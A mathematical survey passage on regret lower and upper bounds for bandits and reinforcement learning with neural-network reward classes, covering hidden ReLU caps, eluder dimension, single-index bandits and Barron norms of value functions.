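Their lower bound for uniform error holds for any kernel and any n actions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the kernel's eigenvalues under some distribution over actions. Then some function in the unit ball of the RKHS is zero at all n actions and has absolute value at least

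√(λₙ₊₁ + λₙ₊₂ + …)

somewhere else. Long and Han give a short proof. Among functions of norm 1 that vanish at the n actions, the largest possible value at x is the distance, in the RKHS, from k(x, ·) to the span of the functions k(xᵢ, ·). Averaged over x, the squared length of k(x, ·) is the sum of all the eigenvalues. An n-dimensional span can account for at most the n largest, so the average squared distance is at least the sum of the rest, and at some x the distance is at least the square root of that sum.

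This function and its negative both produce only zeros as data, so any estimate is wrong by at least the stated amount for one of them. Choosing the actions adaptively doesn't help, because a learner that sees only zeros could have fixed its actions in advance.

On the sphere with the uniform distribution, the j-th eigenvalue is of order j^(−d/(d−1)) for the ReLU NTK and j^(−(d+2)/(d−1)) for the ReLU random-feature kernel. Summing the tails and taking the square root gives a uniform error of at least order

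n^(−1/(2d−2)) for the NTK and n^(−3/(2d−2)) for random features.

Long and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from the denominator of these exponents, which drops the square root from their formula. Their version is true but weaker. The second bound also holds for the Barron ball, because it contains the random-feature ball.

With n noisy observations at random inputs, the best achievable root-mean-square error shrinks as n^(−d/(4d−2)) for the NTK ball and n^(−(d+2)/(4d+2)) for the random-feature ball. Both rates approach n^(−1/4) as the dimension d grows. For random features in 100 dimensions, halving this error takes about 15 times as much data, while halving the lower bound on uniform error takes 2⁶⁶ times as much, even without noise.

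By Siegel's theorem, there is always a small network with a small uniform error. The obstacle is that the learner can't tell from the data which network it is.

Optimistic algorithms have the same problem. Their upper confidence bound must lie above the true reward at every action, whichever function in the ball is the true reward. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere. After n observations, the upper bound at x must be at least as high as the largest value at x of any function in the ball that is zero on the data, since that function could still be the true reward. Long and Han conclude that, if k(x, x) ≤ 1, the upper bound overshoots by at least λₙ₊₁ + λₙ₊₂ + … on average over the actions. This sum has no square root because they bound the average distance from below by the average squared distance. For random features in a hundred dimensions, the sum is of order n^(−1/33), so a million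 observations of zero reduce this lower bound on the overshoot by only about a third.

The uniform bound implies high regret for a learner that doesn't randomise. Some reward function in the Barron ball is zero at all T actions the learner takes but has a peak of order T^(−3/(2d−2)), so the regret is at least of order T^(1−3/(2d−2)). In ten dimensions this lower bound is of order T^0.83, even without noise.

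### Regret over the whole sphere

When observations are noisy, Ma and Scarlett's lower bound applies to the random-feature ball and hence to the Barron ball. Their result requires a lower bound on the maximum information gain from T observations, whereas papers on regret usually bound this quantity from above. On the sphere, the required lower bound can be checked directly.

The sharper form of their theorem gives regret of at least order τ√(T d_T), where τ is the noise level and d_T is the effective dimension of the most informative distribution over actions. On the sphere, that distribution is uniform. Rotating a distribution does not change its log-determinant, and because the log-determinant is concave, averaging over all rotations cannot lower it. Each eigenvalue above ρ = τ²/(B²T) adds at least 1/2 to d_T. The eigenvalue estimate of Long and colleagues holds from below as well as from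 above, so about (B²T/τ²)^((d−1)/(d+2)) eigenvalues exceed ρ. (Ma and Scarlett work on a finite grid of actions, but a fine enough grid barely changes d_T.) For fixed noise, this gives

Regret ≥ c_d · B^((d−1)/(d+2)) · T^((2d+1)/(2d+4)).

The Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 in d − 1 dimensions has the same eigenvalue decay as the random-feature kernel and, like the NTK, leads to the same exponent. For this Matérn kernel, Janz (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, proves an upper bound of order T^((d−1)/(d+2)) on the information gain, which is tight up to a constant factor.

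For an upper bound, the learner can ignore the network structure and use only the slope, which is at most B. Cover the sphere with a grid of N points so that every action is within distance r of one of them, which takes about r^(−(d−1)) points. The best grid point is then at most Br worse than the best action. Ma and Scarlett quote a regret bound of 39τ√(NT) + 2BN for MOSS, an algorithm for finitely many actions with bounded mean rewards. Running MOSS on the grid gives

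Regret ≤ BrT + 39τ√(NT) + 2BN.

The first two terms balance at r = (τ²/(B²T))^(1/(d+1)), up to constants, and the third is smaller for large T. For fixed noise, the regret is therefore at most of order

B^((d−1)/(d+1)) · T^(d/(d+1)).

Both bounds combine published results, and they leave a gap. The table gives the exponents of T and, for comparison, the exponent when each round has only a few actions. The numbers of rounds omit constants.

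| Input dimension d | Few actions per round, upper bound | Whole sphere, lower bound from random features | Whole sphere, upper bound from the grid | Rounds to average regret 0.1 with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 10¹⁰¹ |

### Closing the gap with narrower bumps

The grid has the right exponent, and the lower bound from random features is too low. The random-feature ball is only part of the Barron ball, and the rest contains taller hidden peaks. One dimension is enough to show this. The function

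σ(x + θ) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − θ)

is a triangle of height θ that vanishes outside the interval from −θ to θ. The sizes of its three neurons add up to 4 + 2θ, which hardly changes as the triangle narrows.

In higher dimensions, infinitely wide networks can do the same. The inversion formula for the Radon transform, which recovers a function from its integrals over hyperplanes, expresses any smooth bump on a ball of radius 1 as an average of ReLU neurons with some finite norm C_d. This works directly for odd d, and the even case follows by restricting a bump in d + 1 dimensions. Shrinking the bump to radius θ and moving its centre to a point v on the sphere replaces x by (x − v)/θ in every neuron, which multiplies the norm by at most 2/θ. Scaling the result down to norm B leaves a bump of height Bθ/(2C_d).

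The sphere has room for about θ^(−(d−1)) such bumps without overlap. Suppose the reward function is one of them and the learner doesn't know which. To distinguish a reward of height h from zero under noise τ, the learner needs about τ²/h² observations in the right place, and so about θ^(−(d−1)) · τ²/h² rounds to check every place. If T is smaller than this, the learner usually misses the bump and loses h per round. With h of order Bθ, the two numbers of rounds agree at θ = (τ²/(B²T))^(1/(d+1)), up to constants. The regret is then of order hT, which is

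B^((d−1)/(d+1)) · T^(d/(d+1)).

This matches the upper bound up to a factor that depends only on d. The argument combines the inversion formula with a comparison like Ma and Scarlett's, between a hidden peak and a reward of zero.

Bounding the Barron norm of the reward therefore gives the same exponent as bounding its slope. A bounded Barron norm can still lower the constant, since C_d may be large. Over the whole sphere, the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret is proportional to B^(d−1), so in ten dimensions doubling the norm multiplies the number of rounds by 512. In online prediction with squared loss, by contrast, a bounded Barron norm lowers the exponent as well as the constant.

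The same calculation gives the regret exponent for different function classes. If a class allows a hidden peak of height θ^a within radius θ, the exponent is 1 − a/(2a + d − 1). A larger a makes the peaks lower and the problem easier.

| Function class, norm at most a constant | Height of a hidden peak of radius θ | Exponent of T in the lower bound, d = 10 | Rounds to average regret 0.1, d = 10 |
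|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU NTK ball | θ^(1/2) | 0.95 | 10²⁰ |
| Barron ball | θ | 0.91 | 10¹¹ |
| ReLU random-feature ball | θ^(3/2) | 0.88 | 10⁸ |
| Single ReLU neurons | θ²/2 | 0.85 | about 3 × 10⁶ |

The heights for the two kernels come from the uniform lower bounds above, with data points spaced about θ apart. The height for single neurons comes from the cap in the first example, whose radius is about √(2ε) when its peak is ε.

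### Eluder dimension

Many regret bounds for optimistic algorithms use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for general function classes. It measures how often a new action can surprise a learner whose model fits everything seen so far. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it, for a true function f⋆ and a scale ε, through the longest sequence of actions x₁, …, x_m and functions f₁, …, f_m in the class such that for every i

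|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f⋆(xⱼ))² ≤ ε².

The eluder dimension at scale ε is the largest such m over all true functions in the class and all scales of at least ε. The resulting regret bounds typically grow with the square root of the product of the eluder dimension and T. For linear functions in d dimensions, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε), because d linearly independent actions determine the function. For a ball in an RKHS, it is equivalent to the information gain.

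The eluder dimension of a single ReLU neuron is exponential in d. Suppose f⋆ = 0 and the actions include a set of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1 − ε. For each vector u in the set, the neuron max(0, u·x − (1 − ε)) equals ε at u and zero at all the others. So even after the learner has observed zero at every other action in the set, the value at u could still be either 0 or ε. The eluder dimension is therefore at least the number of such vectors that fit on the sphere, which is exponential in d.

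Li and colleagues state that this number is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) for norm bound R. They use the packing estimate for a solid ball, but the sphere has one dimension fewer, so the exponent for small ε is (d − 1)/2. The difference hardly matters, since the eluder dimension still exceeds 10³⁴ for R = 2, ε = 0.1 and d = 100.

This example needs an activation with a flat region. If the activation's slope always lies between μ > 0 and L, the eluder dimension of a single neuron is at most of order d(L/μ)² log(RL/ε). Every reward then carries some information about the direction of v. ReLU has slope zero for negative arguments, so μ = 0 and the bound is infinite.

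A large eluder dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension is n for the class made up of the zero function and the n step functions that each jump from 0 to 1 at a different integer from 1 to n. But a learner that always plays action n has zero regret, since that action is optimal for every function in the class. The Barron ball with a few actions per round is another example, because the eluder dimension doesn't depend on how many actions the learner can choose from in each round. The ball's eluder dimension is at least exponential in d because it contains the hidden neurons, but SquareCB's regret is of order T^(3/4) or better.

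Another weakness is that the definition takes a worst case over the whole class, including functions that a few observations would rule out. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in logistic models, where the expected cost of action a is 1/(1 + exp(−a·θ)) and θ has length at most S. For large d, the ordinary eluder dimension of the loss class can grow exponentially with S, which is large in applications such as online advertising, where click rates are very low. Regret should be small when the best action has an expected cost near zero, but the exponential factor cancels this advantage in the bound.

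They propose a localised eluder dimension, which counts only sequences at scales between ε and an upper limit σ, and so considers only functions whose excess loss on the past actions is already small. If σ is small enough, the localised dimension of these models is only of order d log(1 + S²/ε). The leading term of the regret bound is then proportional to √(c⋆T), where c⋆ is the expected cost of the best action. The factor e^S appears only in terms that grow logarithmically with T.

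Localisation doesn't help with hidden ReLU neurons. Bakhtiari and colleagues assume that the slope stays above a positive constant, which rules out ReLU. Even without that assumption, a smaller scale would make the problem harder, because more hidden neurons fit on the sphere as their peaks get lower.

### When optimism makes an easy problem hard

*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2022) proves that no algorithm can find a nearly optimal action for neural network rewards with a number of samples polynomial in d. This holds even when the reward is a single neuron max(0, w·x + b) observed without noise. The proof relies on the difficulty of searching for a hidden cap. Squaring the neuron's output removes the kink, but the problem remains just as hard.

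Dong and colleagues give a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−2)) on the required number of samples. The exponent is smaller if the input weights have length 1 and ε is the permitted loss of reward. A cap with peak ε then has a radius of about √(2ε), so about ε^(−(d−1)/2) evenly spread actions are enough to hit it, which is still exponential in d. They also infer that the effective dimension in NeuralUCB's regret bound must be exponential in d for these rewards, since otherwise the bound would contradict their theorem.

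A separate theorem shows that optimism can fail even when the true reward is simple. The reward is linear, θ⋆·x, but the learner allows for any two-layer network of width d. A learner that assumed linearity would need only d actions. The optimistic learner uses the tightest valid upper confidence bound for each action, the highest reward assigned by any network consistent with the data. For almost every cap it hasn't visited, some network matches the linear reward on all past actions and adds a peak inside that cap. The learner visits the cap, finds no peak, and moves on to another. Each visit eliminates only an exponentially small fraction of the candidate networks, so the number of visits is exponential in d.

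Replacing ReLU by an activation with no flat region solves the problem for a single neuron but not for a network. The leaky ReLU ℓ(z) equals z for positive z and αz for negative z, with α between 0 and 1. Its slope is never below α, so the eluder dimension of one leaky neuron is only of order d/α², up to logarithms. Two of them, however, combine to give

σ(z) = (ℓ(z) + α ℓ(−z)) / (1 − α²),

which is an ordinary ReLU. A network with two leaky neurons can therefore hide its reward in the same small cap.

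## What extra structure or weaker goal gives faster rates?

Rewards hidden in a tiny cap make the regret over the whole sphere large. Faster rates are possible if an assumption rules out such rewards or if the benchmark is easier to match. If the reward is a network of a few well-separated ReLU neurons without biases, regret of order √T is possible even when the learner can choose any point on the sphere. The same holds for many rewards that depend on a single direction. Under two weaker benchmarks, the exponent of T in the regret is again 3/4 for network classes with a bounded norm.

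### A few neurons without biases

Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, study rewards of the form

f(x) = σ(θ₁·x) + … + σ(θ_k·x),

where the θᵢ are unknown unit vectors and the learner may choose any x on the unit sphere. All output weights are one, there are no biases, and each θᵢ is at least a fixed distance from every other θⱼ and from its negative. Such a function has Barron norm at most k, but it is a very special member of the Barron ball.

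These conditions exclude the hidden neuron. Without a bias, a neuron is positive on exactly half of the sphere, so a random action activates it with probability 1/2. Positive output weights also matter, because neurons whose output weights have opposite signs can cancel everywhere except in a small region.

The reward is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off. The algorithm OFU-ReLU exploits this in two phases.

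1. It plays random actions and fits a network by least squares. The reward has a kink along each boundary θᵢ·x = 0, and a fitted network that predicts well near that boundary must have a kink in nearly the same place.
2. It freezes the on-off pattern of the fitted neurons. Each action x becomes a vector of k blocks, with a copy of x for every neuron that is on and zeros for every neuron that is off. The reward is linear in these dk features, so the learner runs an optimistic linear bandit algorithm, avoiding actions close to a fitted boundary.

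With two neurons in three dimensions, an action that switches on only the first neuron has the six features (x₁, x₂, x₃, 0, 0, 0).

The first phase may locate a neuron's boundary without revealing on which side the neuron is active. For example, three unit weight vectors at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, reversing all three leaves the reward unchanged. Xu and colleagues add a second set of dk features to correct for reversed neurons, for a total of 2dk.

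The frozen pattern must also be right at the best action x⋆, which requires some distance between x⋆ and the nearest boundary. Let ν be the smallest value of |θᵢ·x⋆|. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

k¹⁴d³ · max(1/ν⁸, d⁴) + kd√T.

The eighth power arises because, with n random actions, the guaranteed error in a boundary shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving that error takes 256 times as much data.

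Xu and colleagues prove that ν is always positive, and a short calculation shows that it is at least 1/(2k). Since σ(z) = max(0, z), the reward at x is the maximum of v·x over all sums v of some of the θᵢ. The highest reward on the sphere is therefore the length of the longest such sum, v⋆, and x⋆ points along v⋆. Adding a missing θᵢ to v⋆, or removing one it contains, cannot make it longer. Expanding the squared length gives |θᵢ·v⋆| ≥ 1/2 in both cases. Dividing by the length of v⋆, which is at most k, gives the bound.

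OFU-ReLU requires ν as an input. The variant OFU-ReLU+ starts with a guess for ν and lowers it with each new batch of rounds. With suitable settings, this adds a term of order k¹⁴d³T^(1/4) to the regret bound. If k is known and the whole sphere is available, OFU-ReLU can use 1/(2k) in place of ν.

The argument fails if an output weight is negative. For example, the reward σ(θ₁·x) − σ(θ₂·x) with θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0.8, 0.6) is highest at x⋆ = (0.6, −0.8), which lies on the second neuron's boundary. No estimate of θ₂ is then accurate enough to guarantee the right activation pattern near x⋆.

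Xu and colleagues tested OFU-ReLU on rewards generated from their own model, with 1,000 random actions available in each round. Over 1,000 rounds and 50 trials, it had much lower regret than a linear bandit algorithm and three versions of NeuralUCB, one of which used the true network structure. OFU-ReLU explored for only 20 rounds, whereas the theorem's formula requires at least 8 × 10¹⁰ for two neurons in ten dimensions, ignoring constants. The experiment supports the idea of freezing the pattern, but it doesn't test the bound, and real rewards may not have this form.

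### One direction and a known link

A single neuron is an example of a ridge function, f(θ·a), which depends on the action a only through its inner product with one unit vector θ. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, assume that the learner knows the link function f but not θ, and may play any a in the unit ball. For f(z) = z³, they show that the best achievable regret is of order

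min{T, d³ + d√T},

up to logarithms. The term d³ is a burn-in cost. A random action has an inner product of about 1/√d with θ, so in a hundred dimensions its reward is about 0.001, while the best action earns 1. The learner needs about a million rounds to find an action whose inner product with θ is at least 1/2. From then on the problem is like a linear bandit, with regret of order d√T. The total regret therefore grows linearly for a million rounds, stays nearly flat until about round 10⁸, and only then grows like √T.

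Let x be the largest inner product found so far. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that one more observation can raise x² by at most about f(x)²/d. For an odd or even link, the burn-in therefore takes at least about

d ∫ d(x²)/f(x)²

rounds, with x running from about 1/√d to 1/2. For f(z) = z^p with p ≥ 2, this is of order d^p, and a matching algorithm exists. Most of that time passes near the start, where the reward is faintest. For a hidden neuron, f is zero until x exceeds 1 − ε, which is why its burn-in is exponential in d.

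Optimism is slower than necessary here even when the burn-in is polynomial. For f(z) = z^p, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the standard optimistic algorithm can need d^(p+1) rounds, or 10⁸ instead of 10⁶ for a cubic link in a hundred dimensions. Its confidence set keeps every direction whose total squared error on past actions is within about d of the best fit. A wrong direction typically adds only about d^(−p) to this error per round, so few directions are ruled out before round d^(p+1). Until then, the learner keeps playing actions perfectly aligned with some remaining direction, because their predicted reward is 1, instead of building on an action that has given a small but real reward.

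The same lower bound applies to any method that relies only on a regression method's total squared error, as SquareCB does. A particular regression method might do better, but proving this would require more than a bound on its total squared error.

Optimistic algorithms do better when the possible reward functions are simple near their best actions. In *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023) construct functions on a circle that are linear around the best action but take arbitrary small values at N points elsewhere. The eluder dimension is at least N, while their dissimilarity dimension is at most 16. It counts functions in a sequence only if their best actions are all clearly suboptimal, by about the same amount, under the later functions. Their regret bound for optimistic least squares grows with this dimension, so it does not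 depend on N. For ReLU neurons with a bias, the dissimilarity dimension is still exponential in d.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent achieves the best rate for many links. The algorithm in *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) keeps an estimate of θ and plays that estimate plus a random perpendicular component. After each reward, it takes one gradient step on the squared error and rescales the estimate to length 1. For f(z) = z^p with odd p ≥ 3, a short test first finds a starting point whose inner product with θ is at least 1/√d, and the regret is then of order min{T, d^p + d√T}. Methods that fix their actions in advance need at least d^(p+1) rounds for the burn-in alone.

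The theorem requires an increasing link function that is roughly linear near 1 and, on [0,1], either is convex or has slope bounded away from zero. A ReLU neuron without a bias satisfies the slope condition, so its regret is of order d√T. During the run, the weight vector turns from nearly perpendicular to θ to nearly parallel to it. An NTK analysis does not allow for this kind of feature learning.

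The assumption that θ has length 1 also matters. If its length is r, the reward z^p is multiplied by r^p and the burn-in grows to about d^p/r^(2p) rounds. An adversary can choose r so that the burn-in lasts for all T rounds, which gives regret of order √(d^p T). *Optimal Gradient-based Algorithms for Non-concave Bandit Optimization* achieves this rate and extends the approach to two-layer networks with polynomial activations.

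### An unknown link

If the learner doesn't know f, it can still estimate θ from random features. For x with a standard normal distribution and y the observed reward, Stein's identity says that

E[y·x] = E[f′(x·θ)] · θ.

The average of reward times features therefore points along θ for any link whose average slope is nonzero, which excludes f(z) = z². In *Single Index Bandits*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a version of this identity that holds for any known feature density. In their setting, each round offers a fixed number of actions with features drawn from that density. They obtain regret of order √T for increasing links and, when the features are normal, T^(3/4) for general links.

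*Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) lowers the regret exponent for general links to 2/3 and proves that this is optimal. The algorithm first estimates θ, then divides the possible values of x·θ into about T^(1/3) bins and treats each bin as one action. The binning step applies the earlier grid argument for functions of bounded slope to a line instead of a sphere, so the exponent no longer depends on d.

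The dimension still affects how long the learner must explore. Estimating θ accurately enough takes about d²T^(2/3) rounds, which is less than T only if T exceeds d⁶. This threshold is a million rounds in ten dimensions and 10¹² in a hundred. Regret is also measured only against the best of the few available actions, not the best action on the whole sphere.

*Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) reports a similar gain for smoother links. When the link has β derivatives, the best mean-square regression error improves from n^(−2β/(2β+d)) to n^(−2β/(2β+1)). For β = 1 and d = 10, the improvement is from n^(−1/6) to n^(−2/3). Dey and colleagues leave open the case of several unknown directions and an unknown link. OFU-ReLU handles several directions, but only because each link is known to be a ReLU.

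### Settling for a local maximum

Dong and colleagues respond to their impossibility theorem by changing the benchmark. An action is an approximate local maximum if the reward has a small gradient there and curves upwards only slightly, if at all, in every direction. Local regret compares the learner's reward in each round with the reward of the worst approximate local maximum.

The ViOlin algorithm fits a model of the reward by online learning, then plays the action with the highest predicted reward, with no bonus for uncertainty. The model must predict the reward and also match its slope and curvature at the previous action along random directions. The learner measures these by playing a few actions very close to the previous one.

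If the previous action was not near a local maximum, an accurate model shows a direction of improvement, so the action with the highest prediction earns more. With ε as the permitted gradient, the gain is at least of order ε², minus the prediction error. Rewards never exceed 1, so the number of rounds spent away from local maxima is at most of order (1 + total error)/ε². The online learner keeps the total squared error of order √T, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total error is then at most of order T^(3/4). The local regret is of order

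T^(3/4)/ε².

The norm affects the bound through sequential Rademacher complexity, which controls the squared error. For two-layer networks, Dong and colleagues require the absolute input weights of each neuron to sum to at most 1, and the absolute output weights of the network to sum to at most 1, so the path norm is at most 1. The bound depends on d only logarithmically and doesn't depend on the width. The activation must have three bounded derivatives, which rules out ReLU but not a smoothed version. For ε = 0.1, reaching an average local regret of 0.1 takes about 10¹² rounds, ignoring constants.

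The method needs noiseless rewards because it measures slopes from tiny differences in reward. This requirement is partly unavoidable, since with Gaussian noise every algorithm needs at least on the order of d observations to find an approximate local maximum, even if the reward is linear and θ is one of the d coordinate directions.

How useful the guarantee is depends on the reward function. For a smoothed hidden neuron, every action outside the cap has zero reward and zero gradient, so it counts as a local maximum, and a learner that stays there forever has no local regret. If instead all output weights are negative and the activation is convex and increasing, the reward is concave in the action, so every local maximum is global, and Dong and colleagues obtain ordinary regret of order T^(7/8). They also extend ViOlin to reinforcement learning with deterministic transitions and randomised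 policies. The policy's parameters replace the action, and the local regret is again of order T^(3/4) when the class of transition models has sequential complexity of order √T.

### Competing with a distribution over actions

Smoothed regret keeps the global comparison but replaces the single best action with a distribution that cannot concentrate on a tiny region. Given a base distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the sphere, and a fraction h, the benchmark is the average reward over the best fraction h of actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) uses smoothed benchmarks for large action sets without known structure and gives efficient algorithms whose guarantees do not depend on the number of actions.

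A simple way to get such a guarantee is to combine random sampling with SquareCB. In each round, draw N = (ln T)/h actions from the base distribution and let SquareCB choose among them. The probability that none of them belongs to the best fraction h is at most (1 − h)^N ≤ 1/T. If one does, its expected reward equals the benchmark, and the best of the N is at least as good. The smoothed regret is therefore at most

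√(2NTR) + 1,

where R is again the squared-loss regret of the regression method. For a Barron ball of radius B, this is of order √(B/h) · T^(3/4) · (log d)^(1/4), up to powers of log T. With h = 0.01 and a million rounds, the learner draws about 1,400 actions per round.

The rate is this good because the benchmark barely reflects rewards confined to very small regions. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, a reward of up to 0.5 lies in a cap that covers about 1 in 20 million of the sphere. With h = 0.001, the benchmark is at most 0.000025 per round, so missing the cap adds almost nothing to the regret. Lowering h to the cap's share of the sphere would include the full reward in the benchmark, but it would also multiply the number of rounds needed for a given average regret by about 400 million.

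## When does a reward or value function have a small norm?

The bounds so far hold for a fixed norm bound B, but the B that a reward or value function requires can grow with the dimension d or the episode length H. A reward with a flat top can have a Barron norm exponential in d. In an environment with very simple dynamics, even a rough approximation to the optimal value function can need a norm of order 2^H.

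### The Fourier condition

The usual way to show that a Barron norm is finite is to bound the second-order Fourier integral

∫ ‖ξ‖² |f̂(ξ)| dξ.

This works because f is a weighted sum of waves cos(ξ·x + φ), and the norm of each wave can be bounded. Each wave is a function g of the single number z = ν·x, where ν is the unit vector in the direction of ξ. On a bounded interval, a smooth function of one variable is a straight line plus a combination of ReLUs, and the ReLU with its kink at t has output weight g″(t). Since |g″| is at most ‖ξ‖², the wave's norm is at most of order 1 + ‖ξ‖ + ‖ξ‖². Adding up these bounds with weights |f̂(ξ)| gives the Fourier integral plus lower-order terms. *Regularity of Second-Order Elliptic PDEs in Spectral Barron Spaces* (2026) calls norms of this Fourier type "spectral Barron norms".

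The Gaussian bump exp(−‖x‖²/(2w²)) is easy to check. Its Fourier transform is a normal density with variance 1/w² in each coordinate, so the integral is exactly d/w². With w = 0.3, the bump falls from 1 at the centre to 0.004 at distance 1, and the integral is about 11d. The norm of this bump grows at most linearly with the dimension. (Input weights and inputs have Euclidean length here.)

### A peak is cheap and a plateau is expensive

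Wojtowytsch (2022), in *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks*, found the radially symmetric function with the smallest norm that equals 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. For odd d, its norm is about 3.7d, not counting biases. The biases in the construction lie between 0 and 1, so including them at most doubles the norm. Such a bump was the hidden reward in the lower bound for regret over the whole sphere, so the constant C_d in that bound need only grow linearly with d.

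Now require the value 1 on a whole ball of radius ε. Wojtowytsch proves that the norm is then at least of order

ε² √d · (1 − ε²)^(−(d+1)/2).

The exponential growth follows from averaging the function over rotations, which turns it into f(x) = E[g(ν·x)], where ν is a random unit vector and g is a function of one variable. Since f equals 1 on the small ball, g must equal 1 between −ε and ε. At a point x with ‖x‖ = 1, the average of g must be zero. In high dimension, ν·x lies between −ε and ε for all except a tiny fraction q of directions, so g must average about −1/q over that fraction. Because the slope of g is at most the norm of f, the norm must be at least about 1/q. For ε = 0.5 and d = 101, 1/q is more than 10 million, compared with about 370 for the peak.

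A reward of this kind is natural: the learner earns 1 anywhere within half a metre of a goal and nothing beyond a metre. What makes it so expensive is the demand for an exact plateau. The function

1 − (1 − exp(−4.5‖x‖²))⁶

is at least 0.90 within distance 0.5 and at most 0.07 beyond distance 1. Multiplying out the power gives a combination of six Gaussians with a total Fourier integral of at most 1,728d. In 1,001 dimensions that is under two million, while the exact plateau needs a norm above 10⁶⁰. The approximation has its own price, because an error of 0.1 in the reward model can add regret that grows linearly with T.

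A second hidden layer also removes the problem. Wojtowytsch shows that the weight penalty for an exact plateau then grows only like d^(1/3)/(1 − ε).

### Does the Barron space defy the curse of dimensionality?

As a rule of thumb, approximating a function with s derivatives by m terms gives an error of m^(−s/d) in dimension d. Networks of m neurons achieve the rate m^(−1/2) on a Barron ball in every dimension, which would normally require d/2 derivatives. *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* asks whether functions in the Fourier version of the space are in fact that smooth.

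Not all functions in the space have this smoothness in the ordinary sense. The paper constructs one that behaves like a multiple of ‖x‖ near the origin, so it has a kink there. The paper also defines another kind of smoothness by splitting a function into spherical harmonics and applying a separate differential operator to the radial profile of each. Every function in the Fourier space with s = 1 has about (d − 1)/2 derivatives in this second sense, plus one ordinary derivative.

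The paper's introduction concludes that in this sense the space does not avoid the curse of dimensionality. The closing discussion leaves the question open. With (d − 1)/2 derivatives, the rule of thumb predicts an error of m^(−1/2 + 1/(2d)), slightly worse than the proven rate.

The regret bounds hold for a given B whatever the answer. The argument matters for how often B is small, and the entropy estimates used earlier for online prediction point the same way. At resolution β, they are β^(−d) for functions with slope at most 1 and (B/β)^(2d/(d+3)) for a Barron ball. If every function in the first class lay within β of the Barron ball, the ball would need at least as much entropy. Solving for B gives

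B ≥ β^(−(d+1)/2),

up to constants and logarithms. For d = 10 and β = 0.1 this is about 300,000. The exponent is also exactly the (d − 1)/2 hidden derivatives plus the ordinary one.

So for an arbitrary reward with bounded slope, the curse of dimensionality moves from the exponent of T into B. The bounds are useful when there is a reason to expect a small B, such as when the reward depends on few coordinates. For example, a reward that uses three measurements of a patient has the same Barron norm however many entries the medical record holds.

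### What a Bellman step does to the norm

A value function is harder to assess because nobody chooses it directly. It results from applying the Bellman optimality operator

(T*f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)]

once for each remaining step of the episode. It is not enough for the final result Q⋆ to have a small norm. A learner that works backwards fits a network to T*f, where f is its own imperfect estimate for the next step, so T*f must also be a function that the network can learn. Bellman completeness is the assumption that T* maps the chosen norm ball into itself. Most regret theorems for reinforcement learning with these classes assume it or something stronger.

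Long and Han distinguish four conditions on a function space with norm ‖·‖. The names in the table are only labels.

| Condition | Requirement | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Q⋆ lies in the space | None of the others |
| All policies | The Q-function of every policy lies in the space | Realizability |
| Closure | T* maps the space into itself, with ‖T*f‖ ≤ C(1 + ‖f‖) | Realizability |
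| Smoothing | r + E[f(s′)] lies in the space for every bounded continuous f, with norm at most C(1 + sup\|f\|) | All of the others |

Closure does not imply the all-policies condition, and the all-policies condition does not imply closure.

Under closure with C = 2, the norm bound is 2 at the last step and, working backward, grows to 6, then 14, and exceeds two million after 20 steps. Bellman completeness rules out this growth by requiring one radius for all steps. Under smoothing, the right side depends on f only through its largest value, which is at most H, so with C = 2 and H = 20 the bound is 42.

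Taking the maximum over actions can be enough to produce a function outside the Barron space. Suppose one action has the Q-function 1 − ‖x‖ and another has the Q-function 0. Both are Barron functions, since ‖x‖ is a multiple of the average of |ν·x| over random directions ν and has a Barron norm of about 2.5√d. The value function is their maximum, a cone of height 1 that falls to zero at the unit sphere. Its slope is never more than 1, yet its Barron norm is infinite in two or more dimensions. Wojtowytsch explains that the kinks of a Barron function lie along flat pieces, whereas this kink is curved. The kink remains if the environment leaves the state unchanged, but the expectation in T* can smooth it away if the next state is random.

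### A bound that grows linearly with the episode length

Long and colleagues turn this smoothing into an explicit bound. For each action, they assume that the reward has Barron norm at most B_r as a function of the state. They also assume that the next state has a density p(x, a, x′) relative to some fixed distribution ρ, and that this density has norm at most B_p as a function of the current state x, for every next state x′. The Q-function of any policy is then

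Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + ∫ p(x, a, x′) V(x′) dρ(x′).

The integral is a weighted combination of functions of norm at most B_p. The weights V(x′) lie between 0 and H, so their average under ρ is at most H. By the triangle inequality,

‖Q(·, a)‖ ≤ B_r + H·B_p.

The policy and the shape of V don't matter. The same argument works in an RKHS.

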